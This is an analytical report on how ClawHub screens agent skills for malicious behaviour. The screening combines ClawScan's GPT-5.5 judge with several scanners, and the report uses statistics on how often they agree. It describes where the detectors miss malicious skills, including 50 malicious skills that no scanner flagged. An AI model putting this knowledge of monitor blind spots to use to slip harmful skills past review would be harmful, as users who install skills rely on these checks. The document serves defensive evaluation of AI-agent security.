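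ClawScan checks whether a skill discloses its powers and needs them for its stated purpose. This comparison distinguishes site-deploy's request for shell access from recipe-finder's. A powerful skill can therefore pass. For example, a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's machine through an existing login had a SkillSpector score of 100, and ClawScan rated it clean because its documentation disclosed this behavior. ClawScan rated a remote control for Roku televisions suspicious, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it, because the documentation said too little about a way to send it commands through Telegram.

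ClawHub shows users two separate results. The audit status tells them how to respond, from "Pass" through "Review" and "Warn" to "Malicious", and the risk level indicates how much power the skill has when it works as intended. On the audit page for *Openclaw Tools*, a guide to finding other skills, ClawHub rates the skill low risk but still advises users to verify the source of the package the guide suggests running, because the command can download and execute remote code.

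### Changes since June 2026

In July OpenClaw released its review system as an open tool. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) includes a configuration supposed to match the one ClawHub runs. This configuration uses SkillSpector, the static rules and GPT-5.5 as judge, but not VirusTotal. Yet on 9 July OpenClaw's description of the audits still listed VirusTotal among the evidence ClawScan received.

By 21 September OpenClaw had added A.I.G, the Tencent scanner that appears as AI-Infra-Guard in the MalSkillBench results. A.I.G checks a skill's instructions for vulnerability patterns and passes its findings to ClawScan. Like SkillSpector, it cannot block a skill alone. The version in use can't inspect one kind of compiled code, so until Tencent supplies a fix, ClawHub rejects any skill that contains that code.

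VirusTotal was still on the audit page in September, but OpenClaw had removed it by 25 November without explaining why on the page. The November page describes a diagnostic test of ClawScan that covers the static rules, A.I.G, SkillSpector and a scanner named Endor. So VirusTotal probably no longer contributes to the verdict, though ClawHub may still use it elsewhere.

Tencent became an OpenClaw sponsor in March, days after a public dispute with OpenClaw's founder, according to Caixin's *Tencent Joins OpenClaw Sponsors After Data-Scraping Spat With Founder* (2026). OpenClaw tests proposed changes to ClawScan on part of SkillTrustBench, which Tencent Zhuque Lab, the team behind A.I.G, developed with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. A good result on that benchmark is therefore weaker evidence for adding A.I.G than a good result on an unrelated test set.

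Some reviews fail for ordinary technical reasons. One of OpenClaw's diagnostic tests uses a skill whose review timed out even though the skill contained only one file of about eight kilobytes. ClawHub labels such audits "Pending" or "Error", and neither label means the skill is safe.

User reports remain part of the system. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, moderators can hide or block a listing, and ClawHub checks daily for signs that a publisher is abusing the registry. A publisher who crosses a set threshold may get an automatic warning, then an automatic ban if the signs persist past the deadline.

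### How often the scanners flag the same skill

Koc and colleagues studied the latest public versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the total. Of those, 29,153 (81.9%) were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the whole collection.

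To compare two scanners, they calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of skills that both flagged divided by the number that at least one flagged. Suppose scanner A flags 50 of 100 skills and scanner B flags 10, with 8 on both lists. Together they flag 52 different skills, so the overlap is 8/52, or about 15%.

Two scanners can also agree by chance. A and B give the same answer on 56 of the 100 skills, because both flag 8 and neither flags 48. If each had flagged skills at random at the same rates, they would be expected to agree on 50, with 5 flagged by both and 45 by neither. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, then

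κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.56 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.12.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Neither overlap nor kappa can get very high when one scanner flags far more skills than the other, so both results look poor even though A flagged eight of the ten skills B flagged. If A had flagged all ten, the overlap would still have been only 10/50, or 20%, and kappa only 0.2.

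On ClawHub, SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, VirusTotal 5,225 and the static rules 4,434. Because these totals limit how far any two checks can overlap, the table also gives the highest overlap each pair could have reached.

| Pair | Flagged by both | Overlap | Highest possible overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static rules | 586 | 6.5% | 84.9% | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 15.9% | 0.045 |
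| Static rules and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13.5% | 0.082 |

SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static rules flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged. It flagged 49% of all skills, so both overlaps are higher than chance would produce, especially the one with the static rules. Of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged, SkillSpector flagged 26,527, so the 81.9% figure mostly reflects how readily SkillSpector raises an alert.

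The overlap between VirusTotal and the static rules is much better evidence of disagreement. They flagged similar numbers of skills, so they could have overlapped almost completely, but they had only 586 in common. Random flagging at the same rates would have produced an overlap of about 343.

### Why the pattern reverses for malicious skills

The scanners also differ in which skills they flag. Koc and colleagues grouped the skills by ClawScan's final verdict.

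| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static rules flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the malicious skills but few of the suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues attribute this difference to what each scanner examines. ClawScan's "suspicious" category covers excessive permissions and poor disclosure, which SkillSpector is designed to find, while many of the malicious skills carried harmful code that antivirus engines recognise.

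That explanation is plausible but incomplete. SkillSpector flagged a third of the clean skills, mostly for having broad powers. Even if it overlooked the malware, it should have flagged a fair number of the malicious skills for the same reasons. Perhaps the malicious skills had unusually narrow powers. Missing results could also be responsible, because Koc and colleagues count a missing or failed scan as no flag, and 1,247 skills had no usable SkillSpector result. They don't say how many of those 1,247 were malicious, so the group could include all 192 malicious skills that SkillSpector did not flag.

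VirusTotal's 72.8% does not measure recall either, because GPT-5.5 saw VirusTotal's results before giving its verdict, and a detection may have contributed to the malicious label. GPT-5.5 did not simply copy those results, though. Of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged, ClawScan rated 1,847 clean and only 150 malicious. Without human labels, nobody can tell how often VirusTotal raised a false alarm and how often ClawScan dismissed a real threat.

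Of the 206 skills labeled malicious, 50 (24.3%) had no flags from any scanner. Koc and colleagues attribute these verdicts to the skills' provenance, metadata and moderation history. These verdicts are the most direct sign in the data that information from outside the scanners affects ClawHub's decisions, but they don't establish that the 50 decisions were right. ClawScan also applies the malicious label to skills that break the registry's rules without attacking the person who installs them, such as one that openly promoted ways for automated browsers to get around websites' bot checks.

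SkillSpector's data-exfiltration alerts appeared on 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues point out that the alerts were more common by count among clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996), since a legitimate skill may have good reason to send data, but there were also many more clean skills. Alerts about dangerous code separated the groups much better, appearing on 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

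### Does disagreement show that layers are needed?

Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry needs several layers of checks and should not let any one scanner decide. Two of the six authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and four for NVIDIA, so the conclusion supports a system that their employers had just built together. They acknowledge that GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts and that the study measures whether scanners agree, not whether they are correct. *ClawScan* cites the study as finding that several scanners with a judge work better than any single scanner, which the study did not test.

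Scanners can disagree without any of them finding an attack. A comparison on ramimac.me looked at the five skills that each of eight scanners, none of which used a language model, had flagged most strongly. The 40 entries covered 35 different skills, none of them malicious, so combining the lists would have given reviewers more to read without finding an attack. In a separate check, however, five of the eight scanners detected one known malicious skill.

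SkillSpector's many alerts may add a similar burden. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran it without its language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They reviewed all 276 high or critical findings, judged 269 of them to be false alarms, and concluded that none of the items was malicious. SkillSpector also blocked nine of ten malicious skills they had planted. The test was small and self-reported, and ClawHub's results come from a different set-up, but it illustrates why ClawHub treats SkillSpector's findings as advice.

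The value of several layers also depends on how a registry combines them. If ClawHub had blocked every skill with at least one alert, it would have caught 156 of the 206 malicious skills but blocked more than half the registry. If it had required all three scanners to agree, it would have caught at most 14. Neither rule is usable, so ClawHub relies mostly on ClawScan, whose accuracy the study does not measure. GPT-5.5 expressed high confidence in 87.1% of its verdicts, but that does not show how often they would match human labels.

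Tests with known answers give stronger evidence for combining scanners. In MalSkillBench, VirusTotal caught more of the skills found in the wild than AI-Infra-Guard did, but far fewer of the full collection, so different methods can catch different attacks. This makes it hard to assess the effect of ClawScan apparently no longer using VirusTotal's results as evidence. VirusTotal had flagged nearly three-quarters of the skills that ClawScan called malicious in May, but ClawScan may be able to recognise many of them without it, and AI-Infra-Guard may catch others.

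OpenClaw could measure how much each scanner contributes by leaving out one at a time on a sample of skills labelled by people. Koc and colleagues suggest a human-labelled collection that concentrates on disputed cases. That collection would also need a random sample of the 31,853 skills that no scanner flagged, because any attack that all three scanners missed would be among them.
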